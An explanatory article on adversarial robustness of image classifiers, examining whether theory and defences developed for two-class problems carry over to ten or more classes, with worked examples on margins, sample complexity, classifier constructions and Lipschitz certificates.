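# Two-class problems in robustness research, and whether their results hold for many classes

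## Robustness with two classes and with many: the basic definitions

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone deliberately makes a small change to its input. A classifier is a function that sorts inputs, such as photographs or medical records, into a fixed list of classes. In two-class (binary) classification there are two classes, such as "disease" and "no disease". In multi-class classification there are three or more, and their number is usually written K. Much of the theory of why classifiers fail under small changes covers only the two-class case, but researchers measure progress on image collections with ten or more classes. For example, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) proved the theorems in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* for two classes, and the training method they built on those theorems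 now appears on a leaderboard for a ten-class task.

### Attacks, budgets and robust error

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make the classifier err. In *Adversarial Robustness*, a conference tutorial, Mądry and Kolter show a photograph that a neural network labels "pig" with 91% confidence. They add a pattern of noise scaled down by a factor of 200, and the network labels the result "airliner" with 99% confidence. The two pictures look the same to a person. Random noise of the same strength would usually leave the label unchanged. Researchers described the effect in deep networks in 2013, and Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, judge that networks are still nowhere near as robust as human vision.

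An attacker with no limits could replace the picture of a pig with one of an airliner, so the definition must limit how much the attacker can change the input. This limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε, and is measured in a stated norm (a way of assigning a size to a list of numbers). Most papers use one of two norms. The Euclidean norm is ordinary straight-line length. The maximum norm is the largest change to any single number in the input, however many others change.

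Robustness research very often uses two image collections, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST contains small grey images of handwritten digits, in ten classes. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, also in ten classes, among them cats, horses and planes. With three colour values per pixel, a CIFAR-10 image is a list of 3,072 numbers. The usual budget for these images is 8/255 in the maximum norm, which means that each number may change by up to 8 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. The norm is only a stand-in for "looks the same to a person", and it no longer works as one when the budget is large. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an attacker who can move each pixel by more than half the scale can turn any image into a uniform grey square.

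Robust error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong under some perturbation within the budget, and robust accuracy is one minus that share. Inputs that the classifier gets wrong without any perturbation also count, so robust error is never lower than ordinary error. Zhang and colleagues split robust error into ordinary error plus the share of correctly classified inputs that lie within the budget of a decision boundary.

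Ordinary error and robust error can differ greatly. Zhang and colleagues give a toy example in which the line from 0 to 1 is cut into an even number of stripes of width ε, and the two classes alternate from stripe to stripe. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly has an ordinary error of zero but a robust error of 100%, because a step of size ε from any point can reach a stripe of the other class. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. No classifier can have a robust error below one half, because each point has a partner exactly ε away with the opposite label, and a classifier that is robustly right about one must be wrong about the other. One half is therefore the optimal robust error for this problem, meaning the lowest that any classifier could reach on the given distribution and budget.

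### Finding perturbations and training against them

Most attacks use the same tools as training, a loss and its gradient. The loss is a number that is high when the network's answers are bad. In training, the gradient measures how the loss would respond to a small change in each of the network's parameters, and an algorithm uses it to adjust the parameters to lower the loss. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. Cross-entropy is a surrogate loss, a smooth function that training minimises in place of the error rate, which is intractable to minimise directly.

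An attacker keeps the parameters fixed, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and changes the input to raise the loss. The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts from a random point within the budget and takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss fastest. Under the maximum norm, that means moving every pixel by the same small amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. If the step takes the input outside the budget, PGD moves it to the nearest permitted point. PGD then repeats the process from the new point. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD with seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, and used twenty steps for their hardest test.

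PGD can miss the highest loss in the permitted region, because the loss rises and falls in complicated ways and a climb may end on a minor peak. Mądry and colleagues checked this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images per collection, and the final losses were tightly bunched, with no outliers. This is decent evidence that other gradient methods would not do much better, though it can't exclude a rare high peak that none of the climbs reached.

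At each training step, adversarial training perturbs the current batch of examples with PGD and then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed examples. The aim is to find the parameters θ that minimise the average, over examples (x, y), of the maximum of L(θ, x+δ, y) over all permitted perturbations δ, where L is the loss and y the correct class. In the 2017 experiments, this produced an MNIST network with 89.3% accuracy under the strongest attack tried, at a budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a CIFAR-10 network with 45.8% at a budget of 8/255.

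Robustness has improved slowly since then. In April 2026, the RobustBench leaderboard listed an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy on clean images and 0.0% under attack. The best entry had 93.68% on clean images and 73.71% under attack. Robust networks are also usually less accurate on clean images than ordinarily trained ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 96 robust CIFAR-10 networks with ordinarily trained ones of the same or a closely related design, and found an average gap of 7.59 percentage points.

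All such figures are upper bounds, because nobody can try every perturbation. A tester runs strong attacks and counts the inputs that the network still classifies correctly, and a better attack may later succeed on some of those. RobustBench uses AutoAttack, which combines four attacks. According to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), two are variants of PGD that set their own step sizes, one searches for the nearest boundary, and the fourth is Square Attack. One network on the leaderboard scored 75.28% against AutoAttack and would have ranked first, but a PGD attack adapted to that network lowered its score to 73.10%, which put it in second place.

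### Two classes: one score and one boundary

With two classes, a classifier needs to compute only one number, called the score. A linear classifier multiplies each input number by its own weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant b, which gives the score w·x + b. A positive score means one class and a negative score the other. The decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, is the set of inputs whose score is zero. For a linear classifier whose inputs have two coordinates, the boundary is a straight line.

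How far is an input from that line? A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, so the attacker wants the δ within the budget that makes this product as large as possible, with the sign that pulls the score towards zero. Under the maximum norm the best choice is to move every coordinate by the full ε, each in the harmful direction. As lecture notes from MIT work out, that shifts the score by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Under the Euclidean norm the best choice is to move straight along w, which shifts the score by ε times the Euclidean length of w. In both cases the multiplier is what mathematicians call the dual norm of w. The attacker reaches the boundary once the shift equals the score, so the distance is

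|w·x + b| / (dual norm of w).

*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) proves the formula for all p-norms, including the Euclidean and maximum norms. The Euclidean norm is its own dual, and the dual of the maximum norm is the 1-norm, the sum of absolute values. The margin of a correctly classified example is its distance to the nearest decision boundary, and an attack with a budget smaller than the margin can't change the classifier's answer.

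With w = (3, 4) and b = 0, an input x = (1, 1) whose correct class is "positive" has a score of 3 + 4 = 7. The Euclidean norm of w is 5, so the margin in that norm is 7/5 = 1.4. The shortest move to the boundary is (−0.84, −1.12), which lands on (0.16, −0.12), where the score is zero. For the maximum norm, the dual norm of w is 3 + 4 = 7, so the margin is 7/7 = 1, and the shortest move is to subtract 1 from both coordinates. The margins differ because the two norms measure distance differently, so the smaller margin does not mean that the input is more fragile in the maximum norm.

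The same arithmetic explains why tiny changes to an image can shift its score so much. If a linear score on CIFAR-10 images had 3,072 weights, each +1 or −1, an attacker with a maximum-norm budget of 8/255, or about 0.03 per number, could shift the score by about 96 because the changes would all add up. Random noise of the same strength would mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by less than 2.

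A deep network has no such formula, because its boundary is curved. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) estimates the margin by treating the score as linear near the current input, moving to where that linear approximation crosses zero, and repeating until the predicted class changes. The perturbations it finds are small but not guaranteed to be the smallest, so the true margin may be smaller than the estimate.

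### Many classes: highest score wins

A K-class classifier usually computes K scores, one per class, and picks the class with the highest. Each pair of classes has its own potential boundary, which *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (2018) defines as the set of inputs where their two scores tie. There are K(K−1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for ten classes and 499,500 for a thousand. A tie between "cat" and "ship" does not affect the prediction at an input where "horse" scores higher than both.

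Each input in a K-class problem has K−1 wrong classes, so an attacker can choose among wrong classes only when K is greater than two. In *Robustness from Simple Classifiers*, Qian, Kalimeris and colleagues (2020) separate targeted attacks, which push the input into one particular wrong class, from untargeted attacks, which accept any wrong class.

If each class has a linear score with its own weights, the distance from an input to a tie with a rival class is the difference between the two scores divided by the dual norm of the difference between the two weight vectors. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compute this distance for all K−1 rivals and take the smallest, which is the margin. The margin is a distance between inputs, unlike the score gap, which is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class and is in units of the classifier's output. With more than two classes,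 the highest-scoring rival need not be the nearest one.

With K = 2, nearly all of these definitions become simpler. Suppose one class has weights (2, 1) and the other (−1, −3), with no constants. At the input (1, 1) the scores are 3 and −4. Only their difference affects the answer, and that difference is a single linear score with weights (3, 4), as in the worked example. There is only one boundary and one wrong answer, so targeted and untargeted attacks are the same. The margin of every correctly classified input is its score gap divided by the same fixed number. In general, cross-entropy equals log(1 + Σ exp(−gₖ)), where gₖ is the correct class's score minus the score of wrong class k, and the sum runs over all K−1 wrong classes. With two classes the sum has one term, so the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores.

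### Three views and five questions

One view is that two classes isolate the causes of failure. Nar and Sastry (2019) argue on that basis in *Persistency of Excitation for Robustness of Neural Networks* that the study of robustness must start with two classes. Another view is that problems with many classes reduce to two-class problems. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues regard a multi-class classifier as an aggregation of binary classifiers, so they developed DeepFool for two classes first. The last view is that a third class changes the problem itself. Qian and colleagues' finding that classifiers with fewer output classes were harder to fool gives this view some early support.

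The views part on five questions:

- Does the analysis of margins carry over when there are many boundaries instead of one?
- Do training losses that come with a guarantee for two classes keep it for K?
- How much more data and computation does robust learning need as K grows?
- Does a larger number of classes by itself make a classifier easier to attack?
- Do experiments run on two classes come out the same way on ten or more?

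## The case for studying two classes first

Nar and Sastry give two reasons for limiting most of their analysis to two classes. The first is an analogy with hypothesis testing, the branch of statistics for working out which of several possible sources produced some data. Students learn to test two hypotheses before many because the two-hypothesis case already contains the critical factors: two kinds of error, a trade-off between them, and a rule for making the best of that trade-off. Nar and Sastry argue that anyone who wants to know why networks lack robustness, and how to fix it, must likewise start with the simplest case that allows a clear analysis. The second reason is that many critical tasks have only two classes, such as deciding whether a patient has a certain disease or whether a fingerprint belongs to an authorised user.

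Two-class problems are worth studying for a sound practical reason, which is that some real tasks have only two classes. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trace research on adversarial perturbations back to spam filters and malware classifiers, which usually have two classes. But this reason only supports using two-class results for two-class tasks. Whether those results are relevant to a ten-class image classifier depends on how similar the two problems are.

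### Two hypotheses and the Neyman-Pearson rule

Suppose a blood test returns a single number. Healthy people average 0 and ill people average 2, and in both groups the readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The curves overlap, so any rule for deciding who is ill will miss some ill people, raise false alarms about some healthy ones, or both. Tian and Feng (2021), in *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning*, use diagnosis to explain why minimising the total number of errors is often the wrong goal, because a missed illness is more serious than a false alarm. The Neyman-Pearson approach limits the probability of the more serious error and, within that limit, minimises the probability of the other.

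The solution is to divide how likely a reading is among ill people by how likely it is among healthy people, and to answer "ill" when the ratio is above some threshold. No other rule with the same miss rate gives fewer false alarms. In this example a higher reading always gives a higher ratio, so the rule amounts to a cutoff on the reading. If a hospital will accept missing 5% of ill people, the cutoff is 0.36, and 36% of healthy people get a false alarm. To miss only 1%, the hospital has to lower the cutoff to −0.33, and false alarms rise to 63%. Plotting all such pairs of error rates gives the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, which shows all the best available trade-offs. However low the hospital sets its limit on missed illnesses, some point on the curve meets it, because the hospital can call everyone ill.

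### What survives with more hypotheses

The optimal rule keeps the same form with many classes: the highest score wins, with adjustable weights. *Minimax Robust Detection* (Fauß, Zoubir and Poor, 2021) gives the rule for any number of hypotheses, which is to multiply the likelihood of the data under each hypothesis by a weight and choose the hypothesis with the largest product. Tian and Feng prove a version for classifiers, in which the weight on each class's probability is how serious it is to miss that class.

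Two classes allow only two kinds of mistake, so a single curve can show the trade-off between them. Three classes allow six kinds, and ten allow 90, since each of the ten can be mistaken for any of the other nine. With three or more classes, the ROC curve becomes a surface in several dimensions, which *Determination of sample size for a multi-class classifier based on single-nucleotide polymorphisms* summarizes by the volume under it. Researchers can also choose which errors to limit. Tian and Feng describe one version of the problem that caps the total error rate of selected classes, and another that caps particular confusions, such as mistaking class 3 for class 7.

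Ceilings can also conflict. If two diseases produce exactly the same spread of blood readings, a rule that catches 90% of one can catch at most 10% of the other, so no rule can keep both miss rates below 10%. Tian and Feng's algorithms therefore need to detect when no classifier can meet all the ceilings, which the two-class rule never had to do. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) extends this theory to training data with wrong labels.

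So far the analogy holds fairly well. Someone who had studied only two hypotheses would know the right form of rule for ten, but not that ceilings can conflict. The analogy starts to fail in robust hypothesis testing, the part of the field closest to adversarial robustness.

In a robust test, the statistician does not know the exact distribution behind each hypothesis, only a set of distributions that contains it. One common set allows some fraction of the observations, such as up to a quarter, to come from any distribution. The aim is to find the test with the best worst-case performance. Peter Huber solved this problem for two hypotheses in 1965, and he and Volker Strassen generalised the solution in 1973. Their method finds a least favourable pair, which is the two distributions, one from each set, that are hardest to tell apart. The ordinary likelihood-ratio test between these two is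 then the best robust test. When the uncertainty is about stray observations, this test clips the extreme values of the original likelihood ratio so that a few wild observations can't outweigh the rest. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) still uses this reduction to work out how many observations a robust test needs, and *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs* (2026) describes it as the classical principle of the field.

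Fauß and colleagues explain that under useful kinds of uncertainty, no set of three or more distributions is least favourable in the required sense, and they call robust testing of several hypotheses "a fundamentally different problem". With two hypotheses, A and B, the worst case is the one that makes them look most alike. With a third hypothesis, C, making A look more like B may make it look less like C, so no single worst case exists. Their example uses three bell curves side by side, each with up to 25% stray observations, and the worst-case distributions change shape depending on how much weight the statistician gives to each pair.

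Testing the hypotheses two at a time only partly solves this problem. Such tests are still robust to stray observations, but they lose the worst-case guarantee, because a test designed only for A and B may have to run on data from C. Fauß and colleagues report that a test can regain a strict guarantee if it keeps collecting observations until the evidence is strong enough.

Hypothesis testing is only a loose match for adversarial robustness, since the adversary in a robust test alters distributions, while the attacker of an image classifier alters individual inputs. But Nar and Sastry chose the analogy, so it still counts somewhat against them that the central two-hypothesis theorem in robust hypothesis testing has no counterpart for three hypotheses. This gap supports studying two classes first, but it also suggests checking each result again with three classes before trusting it with ten.

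### Horses and planes

Nar and Sastry tested their ideas on two of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, horses and planes. Their explanation of fragility comes from control theory. An algorithm can learn a parameter correctly only if the signals that reach the parameter keep varying enough to reveal its effect, a condition called persistency of excitation. In a multilayer network, the signals between layers tend to collapse into a few dimensions during training. Parts of the later layers then go untested, however many images the training set has.

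Nar and Sastry give the example of a hypothetical unit inside a network that outputs the product of the first two input numbers. If both numbers are zero in every training image, the unit always outputs zero, and training never shows how the later layers would respond to any other value. Perturbing the images barely helps, because if each input number can change by at most 0.02, the unit's output can't exceed 0.0004. Nar and Sastry therefore perturb the signals entering every layer, including the image itself. For each training image, their method finds the perturbation that raises the network's output the most and the one that lowers it the most, then adjusts the parameters to bring both outputs close to the target value. With two classes the output is a single number, so "highest" and "lowest" are well defined. They sketch two extensions to more classes but test neither.

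The network had two convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns, followed by two fully connected layers. The measure of robustness was the share of images the network got wrong as a PGD attack grew stronger.

First they trained the network without any perturbations, once with cross-entropy and once with squared error, which penalises the squared distance between output and target. Neither version had large margins on images outside the training set. Next they trained with perturbations in every layer, with maximum-norm limits of 0.005, 0.010 and 0.020. Small perturbations clearly increased the margins on the training images. The largest ones kept the network from fitting all its training images, but gave the best margins on new images. Last, they compared perturbing every layer with perturbing only the image, both at 0.020. Perturbing only the image greatly increased the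 margins on training images, but the margins on new images did not improve to match. When they perturbed every layer, the margins on training images predicted those on new images well.

This small comparison is clean because both versions use the same network, images and perturbation limit. The perturbations were weak by current standards. On a scale where a change of 1.0 turns a white pixel grey, the limit of 0.020 is about 2.6 brightness levels out of 255, a third of the usual CIFAR-10 limit. The margins are also estimates from only one kind of attack.

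The paper also shows that a result from a simple case may not hold in a harder one, even when the number of classes stays the same. Nar and Sastry first trained a two-layer network on clusters of points in a plane, from six random initializations. Each time, squared error gave a much larger margin than cross-entropy. On photographs, with a deeper network, squared error was not effective either. Both experiments had two classes, so the advantage disappeared as the input grew from two dimensions to 3,072, or as the network grew from two layers to four.

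### A two-class model that isolates one cause

Schmidt and colleagues built a two-class problem in which a shortage of training data is the only possible cause of fragility. Each input is a list of d numbers, and a coin flip decides its class, +1 or −1. Inputs in class +1 are scattered around an average θ, whose entries are about 1 in size, and inputs in class −1 are scattered around −θ. The noise is independent in each coordinate and follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ = c·d^(1/4), where c is a fixed constant. With 10,000 coordinates, d^(1/4) is 10, so the noise in a single coordinate can easily be several times the signal.

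For ordinary accuracy, one training example is enough. The example, with its sign flipped if its class is −1, serves as the weights w of a linear classifier. For a new positive input, the signals in the weights and the input multiply to about 1 in each coordinate, for a total of d. The noise terms multiply to about σ² in each coordinate, but their signs are random, so they mostly cancel and leave a total of about σ²√d, which equals c²·d. If c is small enough, the signal total is nearly always larger than the noise total, so the classifier is nearly always correct. Schmidt and colleagues prove that its error is at most 1% with high probability.

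The same classifier is easy to attack. Under the maximum norm, an attacker with budget ε can shift a linear score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The weights are mostly noise of size σ, which cancels out on ordinary inputs but adds up in this sum. The sum is therefore roughly σ·d, and the attack overcomes the signal once ε is larger than about 1/σ.

More examples help because averaging n of them shrinks the noise in each weight to σ/√n. For the attack to fail, ε·σ/√n must stay below about 1, so n must be of order ε²σ², which is the same order as ε²√d. This rough calculation agrees with a theorem by Schmidt and colleagues, which shows that for budgets up to 1/4, the averaged classifier reaches 1% robust error with on the order of ε²√d examples.

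No algorithm can manage with fewer examples, apart from a logarithmic factor. If n is below a constant times ε²√d/log d, every algorithm has an expected robust error of about one half, no better than a classifier that always gives the same answer. In the proof, the n examples give the learner a best estimate of θ, called z, with a good deal of uncertainty around it. As far as the learner can tell, new positive inputs come from a distribution centred on z, and new negative inputs come from a distribution of the same shape centred on −z. When there are few examples, z is close to zero. If each of its coordinates is smaller than ε in magnitude, the attacker can subtract z from every positive input and add it to every negative one, which makes the two distributions identical. This perturbation doesn't depend on which classifier the learner chose, so it works against all of them.

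A robust classifier exists for this problem. Anyone who knew θ could use it as the weights and withstand any budget well below 1. The failure therefore comes from a lack of data, not from the depth of a network, the shape of its boundary, the training loss or the number of classes. Nar and Sastry hope to separate causes in this way by studying two classes. The theorem does not predict how many images a real classifier needs, because its constants are unspecified and photographs don't follow the bell-shaped distributions it assumes. Schmidt and colleagues point out that the bound might not apply to real images, either because their noise is much smaller or because a network's design builds in useful knowledge about them.

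### The ten-class check

Schmidt and colleagues then looked for the same gap in image collections with ten classes. A network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 correctly classified essentially all of its training images under attack, but only 47% of the test images. Without an attack, it classified about 87% of the test images correctly. On MNIST the gap was small, and robust accuracy was around 90%.

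They also retrained networks on different-sized subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house-number digits. On all three, the networks needed far more examples to reach a given accuracy under attack than to reach it without one. On SVHN, ordinary accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did; the other two collections were too small to show this. These results fit the two-class theory but don't test its formula, because nobody varied the number of dimensions.

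In a second two-class model, every input number is either +1 or −1, and each class has a typical pattern from which individual numbers often deviate. One example is again enough for ordinary accuracy, and linear classifiers again need many more to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds every number to +1 or −1 undoes any attack that changes each number by less than 1, so it needs only one example even under attack. MNIST images are nearly black and white, which suggests that rounding should help there and do little for colour photographs such as those in CIFAR-10. Schmidt and colleagues found that a fixed rounding layer sharply cut the number of examples needed for robustness on MNIST and made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. Both datasets have ten classes, so the two-class model correctly predicted where rounding would help and where it wouldn't in problems with more classes.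 I think this is the most persuasive evidence for starting with two classes.

Nar and Sastry object that Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian model uses a single-layer classifier and data that vary in every dimension. They argue that more data would not help a deep network whose internal signals have collapsed into a few dimensions. The objection does not affect the lower bound, which covers every algorithm. It does affect the claim that enough data brings robustness, which the theorem establishes only for a linear classifier on Gaussian data. Both sides reason from two classes, but they reach opposite conclusions because they simplify different parts of the problem.

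### Where two classes are standard

Theoretical work and toy models often use two classes. Examples include the work of Nar and Sastry, the work of Schmidt and colleagues, and the theorems that led Zhang and colleagues to their training method, TRADES. The robust-testing papers of 2026 still concentrate on two hypotheses.

Image benchmarks with two classes are rare. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed the best-known one, a contest in which a classifier must tell birds from bicycles. Attackers may submit any image, with no perturbation budget, and they win if the classifier is confidently wrong about an image that every human judge finds unambiguous. The classifier may decline to answer, but on no more than 20% of a set of clean images. Brown and colleagues chose the task because people can reliably label any such image, existing methods can already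 reach perfect accuracy on ordinary test images, and no hand-written program could solve it. Clear labels matter more here than in the usual setting because, without a budget, there is no original image whose label still applies, so people have to judge every attack. Zhang and colleagues trained a network for this task with a version of TRADES and report up to 95% accuracy on attacked images when the network could decline 20% of them.

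None of the RobustBench leaderboards that Bunzel surveyed in 2026 has two classes:

| Image collection | Classes | Norm and budget | Robust networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | maximum, 8/255 | 98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | Euclidean, 0.5 | 20 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | maximum, 8/255 | 38 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | maximum, 4/255 | 30 |

Other recent work uses similar collections. *PRBench* (2025), a newer benchmark, includes CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. *How Much Do ℓ₁ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) tests attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) takes 17 of its robust classifiers from the ImageNet leaderboard. The first public comparison of a defence based on two-class theory will therefore usually be on a problem with at least ten classes.

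### Whether the simplest case contains the problem

The obvious objection to starting with two classes is that the simplest case may lack what makes the real problem hard. A weakness that comes from competition among several wrong classes can't occur with only two classes, so studying two-class problems won't reveal it. This happens in robust hypothesis testing, where the conflict between worst cases appears only when a third hypothesis is added.

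Defenders of the two-class approach can reply that fragility already appears with two classes, though a third may make it worse. The horse-and-plane network had small margins on new images, and in the Gaussian model every algorithm fails when there is too little data.

They can add that proofs of difficulty carry over to larger problems. Schmidt and colleagues note that the lower bound for their Gaussian model also applies to any more complicated problem that can simulate it. Suppose two of ten equally common classes follow the model, and the other eight reveal nothing about θ. With too few examples, any classifier will misclassify about half of the inputs from those two classes under attack. The other eight labels don't help, because they are all wrong for these inputs. The two classes make up a fifth of all inputs, so the overall robust error is at least about 10%.

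Remedies do not carry over to many classes in the same way as causes. A method that protects the boundary between two classes may fail with ten classes, which have 45 pairs to protect, just as robust pairwise tests lose their guarantee when the data come from a third source. Nar and Sastry want the two-class case to reveal both what causes fragility and how to address it, but the argument for studying two classes first is much stronger for causes. They tested their own remedy, a training method, only on horses and planes.

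## The case that many classes reduce to two-class problems

A remedy that works for two classes could still be useful for ten if a designer can build the ten-class classifier from two-class parts. There are several standard ways to do this, which differ in how many parts they need and how much of the parts' robustness the whole classifier keeps.

### Building a ten-class classifier

One-versus-rest uses one two-class classifier per class ("cat or not cat", "ship or not ship") and picks the class with the highest score. ROBIN, for example, combines adversarially trained classifiers in this way. Each classifier trains on the whole image collection. With ten equally common classes, 90% of the images belong to "the rest", so a classifier that always answers "not cat" is 90% accurate.

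One-versus-one trains a classifier for every pair of classes ("cat or ship", "cat or dog") and outputs the class chosen most often. Ten classes need 45 classifiers. Each classifier trains only on images of its own two classes, but in use it must also choose between those two for images of the other eight.

Nar and Sastry suggest a hierarchy of classifiers as one way to extend their training method beyond two classes. Each classifier splits the remaining classes into two groups, until only one class is left. If the groups are as equal as possible, classifying an image into one of m classes takes at most ⌈log₂ m⌉ decisions (the base-2 logarithm, rounded up). For ten classes, the hierarchy contains nine classifiers, but each image passes through only three or four.

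Nar and Sastry note that the result depends on the order and grouping of the classes. CIFAR-10 has six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle, so a natural first step is to separate animals from vehicles. That step may be fairly easy, but a later one must still separate cats from dogs. Any grouping leaves hard pairs like this to be separated at some step, and a poor grouping can make that step harder. If the first step puts cats and ships on one side and dogs and planes on the other, a single boundary has to separate both cats from dogs and ships from planes. Nar and Sastry's experiment compared horses with planes, which fall on opposite sides of the natural first split, so it gives little evidence about the harder, later steps.

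Their other recipe trains one network on all the classes together instead of dividing the problem into two-class parts. The network outputs a point in space, and each class has a fixed target point, with all the targets equally far apart. With four classes, the targets are the corners of a regular tetrahedron with edges of length 1, so the network outputs three numbers. Ten classes would need nine. Training minimizes the squared error between each image's output and the target for its class, and the classifier picks the class whose target is nearest to the output.

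The two-class method trains on the perturbations that raise and lower the output the most. An output of three numbers has no obvious "up" or "down", so Nar and Sastry first find the direction in which a permitted perturbation can move the output furthest. They then find the perturbations that move the output furthest forwards and backwards along that direction, and train the network to keep both resulting outputs near the target.

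A theorem about linear models with several outputs supports this step. It shows that fitting each training point under two such opposite perturbations gives the same solution as fitting the unperturbed points with a penalty on the size of the weights. Every penalty has a matching perturbation budget, and vice versa. The result extends to deep networks only by analogy.

For ten equally common classes, the constructions compare as follows:

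| Construction | Classifiers to train | Classifiers run on each image | Classifiers that train on each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-versus-rest | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| One-versus-one | 45 | 45 | 9 |
| Hierarchy | 9 | 3 or 4 | 3 or 4 |
| Equidistant targets | 1, with nine outputs | 1 | 1 |

### How errors combine

Suppose an image passes through four steps of a hierarchy, each with a robust error of 5%. The attacker succeeds by causing a mistake at any one of them. The chance that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their separate chances (the union bound), so the overall robust error is at most 20%.

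The bound is exact only if each step fails on different images. If failures at the four steps are independent, the overall robust error is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%. If the same images fail at every step, it is 5%. Some overlap is plausible, because a blurred or badly cropped image may be fragile at every step, but the four error rates alone aren't enough to calculate how much.

With one-versus-one, nine of the 45 classifiers involve the correct class. If all nine resist the attack, the correct class gets nine votes and no other class can get more than eight. At 5% robust error each, the union bound allows an overall error of 45%. This bound is looser than the one for the hierarchy, because flipping one vote may not change the winner. The correct class would still have eight votes, and another class would need at least eight to tie. An attacker who has to flip several votes must also do it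 with a single perturbation, which the sum of the error rates doesn't account for.

The bound on overall robust error rises with the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, a hierarchy has at most ten steps, so a robust error of 5% at each step gives a bound of 50%. In one-versus-one, 999 classifiers involve the correct class, so each would need a robust error of about 0.02% to keep the bound at 20%.

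A certified radius is a distance from an input within which a proof rules out any change in the prediction. Certified radii combine much better than error rates. If the four steps of a hierarchy have certified radii of 0.9, 0.4, 1.2 and 0.7 for an image, the final answer has a certified radius of at least 0.4, the smallest of the four.

### Certificates from the score gap

Comparing classes in pairs also gives certified radii for ordinary classifiers that pick the highest of K scores. The prediction can change only if another class's score reaches that of the predicted class, so comparing the predicted class with each of the other K−1 classes covers every possible change.

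The usual certificate relies on a limit on how fast the scores can change. A function is L-Lipschitz if moving its input by a distance r never changes its output by more than L·r. Suppose each score is L-Lipschitz and the predicted class leads its closest rival by a score gap g. When the input moves by r, the leading score can fall by at most L·r and the rival's score can rise by at most L·r, so the gap shrinks by at most 2L·r. The prediction can't change while 2L·r is less than g, which gives a certified radius of

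g / (2L).

A stronger assumption gives a larger radius. Suppose the whole list of scores is jointly L-Lipschitz, so that moving the input by r moves the list by a Euclidean distance of at most L·r. If the leading score falls by a and the rival's rises by b, then a² + b² is at most L²r². The gap shrinks by a + b. Because 2ab is never more than a² + b², (a + b)² is at most 2(a² + b²), so a + b is at most √2·L·r. The certified radius is therefore

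g / (√2·L).

With g = 2 and L = 1, the two radii are 1 and about 1.41. They differ because, under the joint limit, both scores can't change at the maximum rate at once. However, the values of L in the two formulas are not interchangeable. If we know only that each of ten scores is 1-Lipschitz, their joint constant could be as high as √10, or about 3.2, and the joint formula would then give the smaller radius.

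Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give a general theorem that covers both results. If inputs and scores are both measured in the p-norm, the divisor is L·2^(1−1/p), which is √2·L for the Euclidean norm and 2L for the maximum norm. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) uses the same formula, and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) cites Tsuzuku and colleagues (2018) for the Euclidean version.

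The number of classes doesn't appear in any of these formulas, but it can still matter in training. Singla, Singla and Feizi (2021) found this in *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100*, which studies networks whose layers are all 1-Lipschitz. In the last layer of such networks, the weight vectors for the different classes usually must be at right angles to one another and have length 1. With 100 classes, training can't turn one vector without adjusting the other 99, and Singla and colleagues argue that learning about one class therefore makes the network lose information about others.

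They dropped the requirement that the weight vectors be at right angles, kept the vectors at length 1, and computed a separate certificate for each rival. They divided the lead over the rival by the length of the difference between the two weight vectors, as for a linear classifier. Here the result is a lower limit on the distance to a tie. Suppose "cat" leads "dog" by 1.0 and "ship" by 1.4, and the weight differences have lengths 0.5 and 1.4. The distances are then at least 2.0 and 1.0, so the certified radius is 1.0, and the limit comes from "ship" even though "dog" is the runner-up. The g/(2L) formula would certify only 0.5. On CIFAR-100, this change raised one network's accuracy on clean images by 4.80 percentage points, and raised the share of images it provably classified correctly under attack by 4.71 points, at a Euclidean budget of 36/255.

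The improvement comes from using the two-class structure more fully. Brau and colleagues point out that with two classes, if the difference between the scores is 1-Lipschitz, the certified radius is the absolute value of that difference, with no factor of 2 or √2. With many classes, a designer can likewise bound the Lipschitz constant of each difference between two scores. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) does this and reports tighter bounds than √2·L or the sum of the two scores' separate Lipschitz constants.

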